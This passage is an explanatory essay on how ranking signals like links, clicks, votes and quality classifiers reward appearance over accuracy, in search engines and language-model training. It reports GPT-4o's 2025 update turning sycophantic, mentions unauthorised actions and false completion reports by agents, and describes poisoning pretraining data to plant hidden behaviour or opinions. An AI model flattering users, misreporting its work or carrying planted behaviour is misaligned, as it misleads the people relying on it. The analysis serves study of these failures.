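One response is to consider who approves as well as how many. Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank, which changes one term of PageRank so that the surfer's random jumps lead only to a small set of hand-picked sites, called seeds. All trust therefore begins at the seeds and spreads along links. At each step a site divides its trust among the sites it links to, and some is lost. The method relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones.

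To choose the seeds, the researchers ranked sites by how much of the web someone could reach from them and took the top 25,000. Many sites near the top were spam, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory. The researchers then kept only the sites listed in a major directory, which left about 7,900. One of the researchers examined the top 1,250 by hand and chose 178. Each had to be free of spam and have an identifiable organisation behind it, such as a university, a government body or a company.

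To test the method, the same researcher graded a separate sample of 1,000 sites, drawn from 20 bands each holding 5 percent of total PageRank. Of these sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost 20 percent of the usable sites in PageRank's second band and 50 percent in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers re-sorted the sites by TrustRank into bands of the same sizes, the top five bands contained almost no spam.

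A link farm that no trusted site links to gets a TrustRank of zero, however many pages it has. But a spammer who gets one link from a trusted site can still use a farm to amplify it. If the target and its boosting pages link to each other, the trust circulates between them, and the target ends up with about 3.6 times what the link alone would give it. Message boards and honey pots therefore remain useful to spammers as ways to get such links.

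TrustRank also gives no trust to good sites that nobody links to, and more than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this mattered little, because such sites ranked low anyway. It matters more if the aim is to find expertise, since a specialist with a new site starts with no trust. Sites were graded on whether they were deceiving search engines, which a careful person can often determine from their links, and not on whether their content was accurate.

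Google's best-known action against artificial links was an April 2012 update later named Penguin. Google said the update noticeably affected about 3.1 percent of queries in English, and more in languages with heavier spam, such as Polish. These figures measure how much the rankings changed, not how many of the sites that moved up were better than the ones they replaced.

Lowering a site's rank for bad links also let people harm competitors by pointing bad links at them. Later in 2012, Google introduced a tool for site owners to disown links. From 2016, Penguin mostly ignored spam links instead of demoting the sites that received them.

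### Clicks and Navboost

A search engine receives far more clicks than links, and the clicks come from ordinary users, most of whom never publish a link. Google's click system, Navboost, records which results people chose for a query and can promote those results when someone searches for the same thing again. Navboost came up repeatedly in the antitrust trial. Nayak called it one of Google's important signals and testified that it draws on 13 months of clicks, down from 18 months before 2017.

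For years Google had avoided confirming that it ranked pages this way. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified about that policy, and press reports of his testimony connected it to worries about SEO and manipulation. Nayak's objection that clicks favour sensational headlines was a second reason for caution. The two reasons are compatible, because a signal can be valuable across billions of searches and still be wrong about many individual pages.

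The crudest way to game clicks is to hire people, or write software, to search for a phrase and click on a chosen result. In 2014 the SEO entrepreneur Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for an obscure phrase and click on a particular page, and it rose from seventh place to first within hours. The test had no control group, and the publicity may have affected the ranking in other ways. An obscure phrase is also the easiest target, because a few hundred clicks can outnumber the genuine ones. A popular query takes many more fake clicks, and they have to look as if they came from unconnected people.

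A misleading title is cheaper, because the clicks are real. Suppose that two pages each appear in 1,000 searches:

| | Honest title | Sensational title |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 200 |
| Visitors who stay to read | 80 | 100 |
| Share of clickers who stay | 80% | 50% |

The sensational page gets more clicks than the honest page, and more of its visitors stay in total. The honest page ranks higher only if the engine ranks by the share of visitors who stay. Even that share doesn't measure accuracy, because a reader satisfied by a confident wrong answer stays just as long as one who has found the right answer.

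### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

Chatbot developers can collect a similar signal by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In April 2025 OpenAI used this data in an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

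OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its models are trained on several reward signals at once, and the signals' relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But it judged that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

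Adding thumbs data to a reward can make a model more flattering even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs data scores them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs data makes up 10 percent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.67 to 0.62. At 20 percent the two replies tie at 0.64. At any higher weight the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes flattery more likely.

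OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so the episode is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only that signal.

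Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, and the company released the model because users had responded well. The trial could hardly have corrected the training signal, because both measured whether users were pleased.

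OpenAI said afterwards that it would block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could help when flattery leads to a decision the user later regrets, but it is unlikely to catch a false statement if the user never learns it is false.

### Chatbot Arena and writing style

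Developers also compete for approval in public. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project, lets anyone type a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer and then learns which models wrote the answers. The site uses the votes to estimate a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also commonly use. On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means a model should win about 64 percent of votes against its rival, and a lead of 11 points means about 52 percent.

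By 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, was ranking surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, suspected that voters were responding to presentation. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that controlling for the length of answers and their use of Markdown (headings, bold text and lists) changed the ranking.

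The correction works by adding style to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + γ × (style of A − style of B))

The regression estimates the model scores, r, together with γ, the average effect of style on votes. If long answers win more often than the models' other results would predict, the regression attributes the difference to γ instead of r.

This removes the average effect of the features the site measures. It applies the same correction to an answer that is long because it covers more of the subject and one that is long because it repeats itself. Developers can also switch to features the formula leaves out. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and they extended the correction to emojis and sentiment. In August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary formula for its search leaderboard,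 where style had different effects and users also favoured answers with more citations.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also gain by entering many models and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the three months before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 in the same period. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

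The highest of several noisy scores is likely to be too high, even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

The size of this effect is disputed. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants; in another, it reports about 50 points from testing 20. The organisation behind the site, now called Arena, replied that the spread of the simulated scores had been chosen arbitrarily. By Arena's own analysis, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies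 had overlapping margins of error.

The first copy's score had a margin of about 21 points either way. As a rough check, if 27 identical models had margins of that size, the highest-scoring one would score about 21 points too high on average. That is more than Arena's estimate, which assumes more votes per model, and much less than 100. Larger gains require variants that differ in how much voters like them.

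Arena regards picking such a variant as a benefit, because it helps providers find their best model. That is reasonable if the score is meant to show what voters like, but less reassuring if a reader takes it as a measure of general ability, since a provider with 27 variants can choose the one whose manner suits voters best. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public response did not address the incentive to do this.

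Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which placed second. When the site tested the version Meta had released, it placed 32nd. The two were different models, and voters strongly preferred the one tuned for conversation. Private testing alone could not have produced such a large gap.

Singh and colleagues also asked what a developer could gain by training on Arena conversations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether any improvement was general.

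| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, hardly moved. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain on the site itself. The paper supports its use of ArenaHard by citing a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and the site's. But that correlation is for models in general, and the judge could still overrate a model trained on this kind of prompt. The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a short round of training on conversations would not normally add much knowledge. The experiment does show that familiarity with the prompts can make a model look better than it is. That familiarity is easy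 to acquire, because 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the next month.

Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. They found that large commercial providers received much more of the site's data than others, which they considered unfair to companies like theirs. Arena answered that any provider could test privately if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

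### How Arena works in 2026

Arena raised $150 million and dropped its previous name, LMArena, in early 2026. Its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants privately and see the results. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. If a provider then releases one of the variants, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with scores that were high by luck, because luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones, but the provider keeps the advantage of having chosen the variant that voters like most.

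Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other repairs to the voting. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users whose voting patterns looked statistically abnormal. In May 2026 it started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found two biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula, as it had done for style.

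The site now also uses signals other than votes. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks by users' behaviour, including whether they download the files a model produces and how often they have to retry. This is close to what search engines did when they added clicks to links, and it has brought similar difficulties. One score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so models got more chances to pass by making more mistakes and no credit for being right the first time. Arena changed the calculation in September.

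In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. A satisfied user might never notice either failure, so the index covers some problems that votes don't measure.

### Can the approvers recognise expertise?

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) tested the question more directly than any of the leaderboard disputes. They generated answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

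Many of the crowd workers probably could not tell which answers were wrong. Wu and Aji had judges rate each quality separately, including accuracy, instead of giving one overall verdict. *Style Over Substance* reports that this significantly improved language models' judgements, above all on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors but cared more about length and grammar, a separate question about accuracy should have helped.

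Collecting more votes does not solve that problem. Suppose voters choose between a plain, accurate answer and a polished one that contains an error. Those who spot the error choose the accurate answer, and 70 percent of the rest choose the polished one.

| Voters who spot the error | Votes for the accurate answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 37% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 65% |

The accurate answer wins only if nearly 30 percent of voters can spot the error. Below that level, more votes make the wrong result more certain. Correcting for style would help because it could bring the 70 percent closer to an even split, where the accurate answer would win narrowly even if only a few voters spotted the error.

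The history of links complicates the prediction. Most people who link to a medical site cannot assess its medicine, yet PageRank was useful enough that Google still includes it in its quality score. They may link to a site because they have heard that doctors trust it, and so pass on a judgement they could not have made themselves. TrustRank does this deliberately, starting from 178 carefully chosen sites and passing trust on through their links. So not every approver needs to recognise expertise, but those who can't need to follow someone who can. A person voting on two anonymous answers doesn't know who wrote them, which removes bias towards famous companies but also prevents the voter from relying on a reputation that experts helped to establish.

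Arena has tried to capture expertise better by ranking models separately on difficult questions. Its Arena Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses the 5.5 percent of prompts that show the most depth and specificity. This selects for difficult questions but not for knowledgeable voters. A cardiologist who asks about a drug interaction can probably judge the answer, while a patient who copied the same question from a hospital letter probably can't, yet their votes count equally. Programmers are in a better position because they can test a model's code before they vote.

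## Resemblance to good writing: page-quality classifiers and training-data filters

A new page has no links, clicks or votes, because these take time to build up. A search engine or a model developer can still score the page by comparing its text with text that people have already judged good. They usually do this with a classifier like those used to filter training data. The classifier turns each page into a list of numbers, such as how often certain words appear or how long the sentences are, and applies a formula that engineers have fitted to pages they trust and pages they don't. It can then score pages nobody has reviewed.

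The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of examples. Suppose the trusted pages are accurate, well edited and formal, and the rest are inaccurate, sloppy and chatty. The classifier could use any of these differences to tell them apart, but editing and formality are visible in the wording, while checking accuracy takes knowledge of the subject. Publishers who can't provide accurate information can usually still make their text well edited and formal.

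### How Demand Media chose its topics

Google built its best-known page-quality classifier in response to content farms, above all Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow. In October 2009, Daniel Roth reported in *Wired*, in a passage quoted by Discover, that an algorithm assigned Demand Media's articles, rather than trained editors. MediaPost's *Is Media A Slave To Search Algorithms?* lists the algorithm's three inputs: the terms people searched for, the prices advertisers paid for those terms, and what other sites had already published.

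Roth gave an example on WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*. People were searching for "cake" and "butterfly" together, advertisers were paying well to appear beside those words, and few pages contained both, so an article about butterfly cakes was likely to make money.

Another program then worked out what people wanted to know about the term. According to Roth's article, as quoted in Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?*, the program could turn "2009 Chevy Corvette" into a question about the car's cost. It also checked how much advertising money earlier titles with similar words had earned. Titles with "best" or "how to" did well, while those with "history of" did badly. The company ended up with a topic and an estimate of what the article would earn over its lifetime.

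Demand Media was producing 4,000 articles and videos a day and expected to reach a million a month by the following summer, about eight times that rate. Its calculation did not consider whether the writer knew the subject, and its budget discouraged hiring someone who did. As a hypothetical example, suppose an article on a drug's side effects will earn $60. The company makes $45 if it pays a freelancer $15 to compile the article from other web pages, but loses $90 if it pays a pharmacist $150 to write it.

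The company had chosen topics that people searched for, so its articles matched their searches and Google's relevance scores didn't reveal the problem. In a 2016 talk quoted by Hobo, an SEO website, Google ranking engineer Paul Haahr said that from about 2008 to 2011 users were complaining about low-quality pages. Google's engineers could see those pages too, but the relevance scores kept rising because a content farm's page can be very relevant. Google was measuring the wrong thing, so it defined a separate measure of quality and began to develop signals for it.

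Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, who led Google's work on ranking and web spam, told *Wired* in 2011 that Caffeine, a new and faster indexing system, had helped shallow pages appear in results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update*.

### How Google built Panda

Google released the classifier in the United States in February 2011 and called it Panda, after one of its engineers. Singhal and Cutts said in the *Wired* interview that Google had sent documents to outside raters and asked them questions about each one, such as whether they would trust the site with a credit card number or give their children medicine that it recommended (extract posted by tedster, 2011, in *Matt Cutts and Amit Singhal Share Insider Detail on Panda Update*). Google used the answers to define low quality.

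The engineers then looked for measurable features that would reproduce the raters' judgements. Cutts said their classifier put sites such as Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and the US tax authority on one side and low-quality sites on the other. Singhal compared the method to plotting red and green points in a many-dimensional space and finding a plane with most of the red points on one side. If each feature is a dimension, the plane is defined by a weighted sum of the features and a cut-off, so a site's score depends on which side of the plane it falls and how far it is from the plane.

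Google checked Panda against one outside source, a recently released browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Google had not used this data to build Panda, yet Panda demoted 84 percent of the few dozen sites that people blocked most. The classifier therefore reproduced a judgement that ordinary users had made independently. But like the raters, most of these users could tell that a page was thin or covered in advertisements more easily than they could tell that it was wrong.

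Panda reportedly affected 11.8 percent of search results (Goddard, 2011, *Google Big Panda Update*), almost four times the share affected by the first Penguin update, which targeted artificial links. Panda applied to whole sites. Gary Illyes of Google later said, in remarks collected by Hobo, that it evaluated the vast majority of a site's pages and pushed the site down if the site seemed to be gaming the rankings. A good article on a mostly poor site could therefore drop in the rankings along with the other pages.

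The update did not demote every content farm at once. Demand Media's eHow was not on the lists of biggest losers that Sistrix, a search-data company, published in February, and it lost visibility only after Google extended Panda in April. One plausible reason is that eHow's articles were edited and looked more like magazine articles than its competitors' did.

In May 2011, Google published 23 questions for site owners who wanted to know what it considered high quality. Some were about knowledge:

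- Does an expert or enthusiast who knows the topic well seem to have written the article?
- Would you trust the information in it?
- Does it contain factual errors?

Others were about production:

- Is the article well edited, or does it look hasty?
- Does the site publish many near-identical articles with slightly different keywords?
- Would you expect to find the article in a printed magazine, encyclopedia or book?

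The last question is about resemblance. Google said the questions were not its ranking signals, but publishers could learn from them what the raters had been looking for. Some answers were much cheaper to change than others. For example, merging near-identical articles and hiring an editor costs less than hiring a specialist for each topic. Both of these cheaper changes make a site more pleasant to read, so by Kleinberg and Raghavan's standard the list rewarded some real improvement. It rewarded accuracy only as far as Google's raters and signals could detect it.

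Hobo quotes a patent from the same period that describes how to predict a site's quality from its phrases alone. The system starts with sites that already have quality scores and records how often each phrase occurs on them. For a new site, it finds the average score of the sites that use each phrase about as often, then combines those averages. Suppose sites that use "click here now" as often as the new site does average 0.3, and sites that use "randomised trial" as often average 0.8. With equal weights, the new site's predicted quality is 0.55. The prediction would be the same whether the site reported the trials correctly or misread every one. The patent shows that Google's engineers had worked out the method, but not that Google used it, since companies patent many methods they never use.

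### From the helpful content system to the November 2026 core update

Google folded Panda into its core ranking in 2016. In August 2022 it launched the helpful content system, which applied a similar design to pages written mainly to attract search traffic. A machine-learning classifier ran continuously and produced a signal for the whole site. A large amount of unhelpful content made all of a site's pages less likely to rank well. Google again published questions for site owners, such as whether the site mainly summarised what others had written and whether readers would feel they had to search again.

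ChatGPT appeared three months later, and the cost of producing fluent, well-organised text fell close to zero. In 2009, a content farm had to pay someone to write each imitation of a good page. The change matters more for resemblance than for most signals, because language models train on encyclopedias and good journalism, among much else, so their ordinary output already resembles the examples that a quality classifier treats as good. Google at first described helpful content as written "by people", but dropped those words in September 2023. In March 2024 it merged its helpful content system into its core ranking and said that it no longer relied on a single signal or system to identify helpful pages.

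Two months later, internal documentation for Google's search systems became public. It lists more than 14,000 attributes that Google stores about pages, sites and links. Google describes one, "tofu", as a "site quality predictor based on content", and another, "contentEffort", as an ["LLM-based effort estimation for article pages"]. Google lists contentEffort with its page-quality data, but the entry gives no formula, weight or purpose.

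SEO writers have attached great importance to this one line. Hobo's *The contentEffort Attribute, the Helpful Content System and E-E-A-T* treats it as among the most significant attributes in the leak and connects it with the helpful content system, but this is conjecture. Zyppy's *Content Effort* also considers effort important, noting that Google's rater guidelines mention it more than 100 times, but concedes that nobody outside the company knows how, or whether, Google uses the score. Google warned against drawing conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information" in a statement reproduced by Ahrefs, an SEO software company.

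If Google does use contentEffort, it is trying to measure something that comes closer to meeting Spence's condition than spelling or length does, because an expert can often write a detailed, original article in less time than a beginner needs. But a language model that reads the finished page can detect only traces of effort, such as original photographs, worked examples or a description of tests the writer says they ran. Whether the signal stays informative depends on how hard those traces are to fake, and language models have made many of them much easier to fake.

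Google now announces most changes of this kind as core updates, which it defines as significant, broad changes to its search systems, made several times a year. The latest ran from November 10 to November 24, 2026, and covered all languages and regions. *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google called it a regular update meant to surface "relevant, satisfying content for searchers from all types of sites". Most site owners noticed its effects only from about November 14.

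Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, compares the update to Google's 2011 Panda update and advises site owners to look at templated folders and subdomains that lost visibility. A templated folder contains pages made from one pattern, such as a page for every town with only the name changed. Google has not said that it targeted such pages, but if Taylor is right, it is still demoting a kind of page that its 2011 questions warned against.

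Google's written advice now puts more emphasis on accuracy. In the autumn of 2026, Google told site owners to fact-check and review all AI-generated content (Schwartz, 2026, *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*). A classifier that scores a page's resemblance to good writing does not measure whether the owner did so.

### The same design in training-data filters

Like Google, developers of language models have to judge the quality of web pages, but with even less time per page. Most of their text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and much of it is spam, menus or machine-generated filler. Their methods are also much like Google's, as four well-known filters show.

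| Filter | What it treats as good | How its developers trained it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted | A classifier learned to tell these from unfiltered web pages |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Pages useful for teaching schoolchildren | Llama 3, a language model, graded sample pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learned to predict the grades |
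| DCLM (2024) | Popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and AI-written replies to instructions | A classifier learned to tell these from ordinary web pages |
| QuRating (2024) | Text that ranks high on one of four qualities, including "required expertise" | GPT-3.5 compared pairs of texts, and a smaller model learned to predict its choices |

GPT-3's developers at OpenAI did not use a fixed cut-off. They kept a page at random, with a probability that rose steeply with its score s:

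probability of keeping the page = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page that scored 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was 42 percent for a page that scored 0.9, 2.6 percent for one that scored 0.5, and 0.2 percent for one that scored 0. The random element let in some pages that did not look like the examples.

Two of these filters were trained partly on user approval, a signal that search engines also use. GPT-3's examples included pages that Reddit users had approved, and DCLM's included answers they had upvoted. The classifiers then gave high scores to any page with similar wording, even if nobody had voted for it.

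FineWeb-Edu's developers prompted Llama 3 to grade pages on an additive scale, with a point for some basic information on an educational topic and further points if the page is coherent, suits a school curriculum and reads like a textbook chapter. None of the points depends on whether the information is true. Material too advanced for schoolchildren counts as a limitation, so a specialist's explanation of kidney failure can score lower than a worksheet about the kidneys. The developers then trained a smaller model, with about 110 million parameters, to imitate these grades, and kept the pages it scored 3 or more.

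QuRating comes closest to scoring expertise, and its developers built it like a reward model, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It scores writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and required expertise. But "required expertise" means the knowledge a reader needs to follow the text, so a confused article full of technical terms may require as much knowledge as a sound one. In the researchers' own tests, selecting for educational value produced the best model.

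GPT-3 is obsolete, but its filter's design is still widely used. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) list models and datasets whose developers have relied on quality classifiers. The models include Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3, and the datasets include FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 models, also uses a quality classifier, with a different cut-off for each topic. QuRating is not on these lists, but later researchers have adopted its idea of scoring several qualities separately and combining them. The largest commercial developers publish little about their current filters, so nearly all public tests concern open datasets.

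### What the classifiers remove and what they find

The usual explanation for why these filters work is that they find web pages similar to the good examples. A study from Apple, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that this is only partly true. They start from what an ideal classifier of this kind computes:

score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

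Here p(good) is how common a type of text is among the good examples, and p(web) is how common it is on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose plain news reports make up 10 percent of the good examples and 5 percent of the web, and annotated proofs make up 1 percent of the good examples and 0.01 percent of the web. News reports are ten times as common among the good examples, but they score 0.67 and annotated proofs score 0.99, because annotated proofs are much rarer on the web.

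Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered with varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for most sets of good examples, the models got better at predicting the examples at first and then got worse as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. If the filter had worked by collecting text similar to the good examples, stricter filtering should have improved these predictions too.

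The explanation lies in the examples themselves. When the researchers divided one set into ten groups by classifier score, stricter filtering improved predictions for the top groups and made them much worse for the bottom ones. Text in the bottom groups looked like ordinary web pages, and the filter had discarded similar text along with the noise, which turned out to help. In another experiment, the researchers used the classifier to build a large set of good examples, then filtered the web again using that set as the reference for quality. Training on the refiltered text gave 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for training on the good examples.

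Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the classifier score measures quality. They reasoned that a model trained on cleaner text should do better, even on messy text, than a model trained on the messy text. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not hold for text sorted by classifier score. They concluded that the score mainly captures similarity of style or subject, and recommended using such filters to remove bad text at scale, not to pick out a small subset of the best text.

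A filter can remove spam and broken pages using surface features alone, because they don't look like articles. These classifiers are weakest at recognizing expertise, such as telling a cardiologist's article from a confident amateur's on the same disease, because both look like articles. Panda's early record fits this if eHow escaped at first because it looked more professional than other content farms.

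### Do the scores follow accuracy?

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's training-data filter and used it to score articles from news sources that fact-checkers had rated as more or less reliable. The scores did not distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, but among school newspapers, articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. The classifier had learned the conventions of news writing, which an unreliable site with competent writers can also follow.

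That comparison involved different articles by different writers, so subject matter could have affected the result. To hold content roughly constant, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information, then scored both versions of each document with three educational-quality classifiers.

| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rewritten documents that newly reached the cut-off of 3 |
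|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6–7% |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, and its main text gives 6 percent. FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of the text it filters, so at either rate a change of style could let in nearly as many documents as already qualify. In a further sample covering 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

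A rewrite can improve a document without adding facts. A clear paragraph teaches better than a jumble of sentence fragments, and some developers rewrite web text in this style to make better training data. Part of the rise may therefore be justified if the score is meant to measure usefulness in a classroom, but not if it is meant to measure expertise or truth, because the rewriting was supposed to leave the claims unchanged. The rewriting model probably made some mistakes, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge makes their figures approximate.

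The researchers traced part of the problem to the grades. Three master's students graded each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's own criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The documents were the ones whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for typical pages may be smaller. The students could also judge whether a page was educational, but not necessarily whether it was correct. Still, a classifier trained on grades that are too high will also score pages too high, even if it reproduces those grades more accurately.

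The harshest test used output from a service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Some website owners who object to AI training send AI crawlers to it. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of the service's responses. Three researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand and found invented facts, faulty logic or misused software functions in 68 percent. The team then ran the text through public filtering systems.

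| Share kept by | Text with deliberate errors | Raw web pages | Real technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's quality classifier alone | 42.6% | 11.2% (English pages only) | – |
| The whole DCLM pipeline | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The FineWeb pipeline | 13.0% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| The C4 pipeline | 50.8% | 15.3% | 55.3% |

DCLM's classifier was almost four times as likely to approve the erroneous text as an ordinary English page. Other rules in DCLM's pipeline removed nearly all of the erroneous text, but they were no better at detecting errors, since they also removed nearly all the real technical documentation. Zhang and colleagues found that the pipelines rejected the text because of its format and never because of its mistakes.

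The comparison of 42.6 with 11.2 percent shows that errors did not stop text from scoring well, but not that the classifier favours errors. Most of the erroneous text was written like software documentation, which a classifier trained to recognise explanations should prefer to the shops, forums and advertisements among the ordinary pages. A fairer test would compare correct and incorrect documentation using the same classifier, but Zhang and colleagues did not report one. Computer code gave a cleaner comparison. StarCoder2, a public system for filtering code, kept 93.6 percent of the sabotaged code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from the software-sharing site GitHub. In the hand-checked sample, 66.5 percent of the code files had defects before filtering, compared with 65.2 percent of the files that remained afterwards.

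### Text planted to reach training data

The evidence so far fits the prediction that data filters attract less deliberate gaming than search engines. Zhang and colleagues searched six monthly crawls from 2026 and found 564 distinct documents from three sites that were generating junk or false text for AI crawlers. They found one such page among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training corpus. By comparison, the TrustRank researchers classified 18 percent of the sites they graded as search spam.

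Even a small amount can matter, however, since earlier experiments found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text an outsider could get into a corpus by posting it on other people's websites, as comment spammers once did to collect links. Their estimate, based on simulated postings, was 0.13 percent of documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Of the altered pages that reached Dolma 3's quality classifier, 47.1 percent passed.

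Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that contained traces of planted opinions, such as a preference for one aircraft maker over another, and the models shifted towards those opinions. Later training on ordinary instructions weakened the effect, especially in larger models. About 40 percent of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15 percent remained in one with 709 million parameters. Current commercial models are far larger, so the experiment does not show how much of a planted opinion would survive in them.

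People who plant text like this want to influence what a model learns, whether to sell something or to spread propaganda. Most SEO publishers don't have that aim, but the pages they optimize for Google may also score well with data filters. None of these studies measured how much of the text that filters keep was originally written for SEO.

### Filtering and benchmark scores

Developers can fairly reply that models trained on filtered text do better. According to Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, models trained on FineWeb-Edu matched models trained on 350 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw English text while using a tenth as many tokens. A later filter for 20 languages matched the full dataset with 15 percent of the tokens.

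Turki and colleagues trained billion-parameter models that differed only in how their training text was filtered, and found modest gains from using a classifier. On a set of Chinese tests, average accuracy was 40.2 percent without filtering, 41.9 percent with a classifier trained on Chinese, and 42.4 percent with one trained on many languages. The corresponding figures for Spanish were 36.4, 37.5 and 38.6 percent.

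Many of the tests have factual answers, so the improvement is evidence that filtering helps models learn facts, but it doesn't show that the filter can distinguish true text from false. Removing spam and menus makes explanations of every kind a larger share of the training data, and if most explanations on the web are roughly right, a model will learn more facts from them. The same filter could let in a minority of fluent but false explanations without much effect on the average score.

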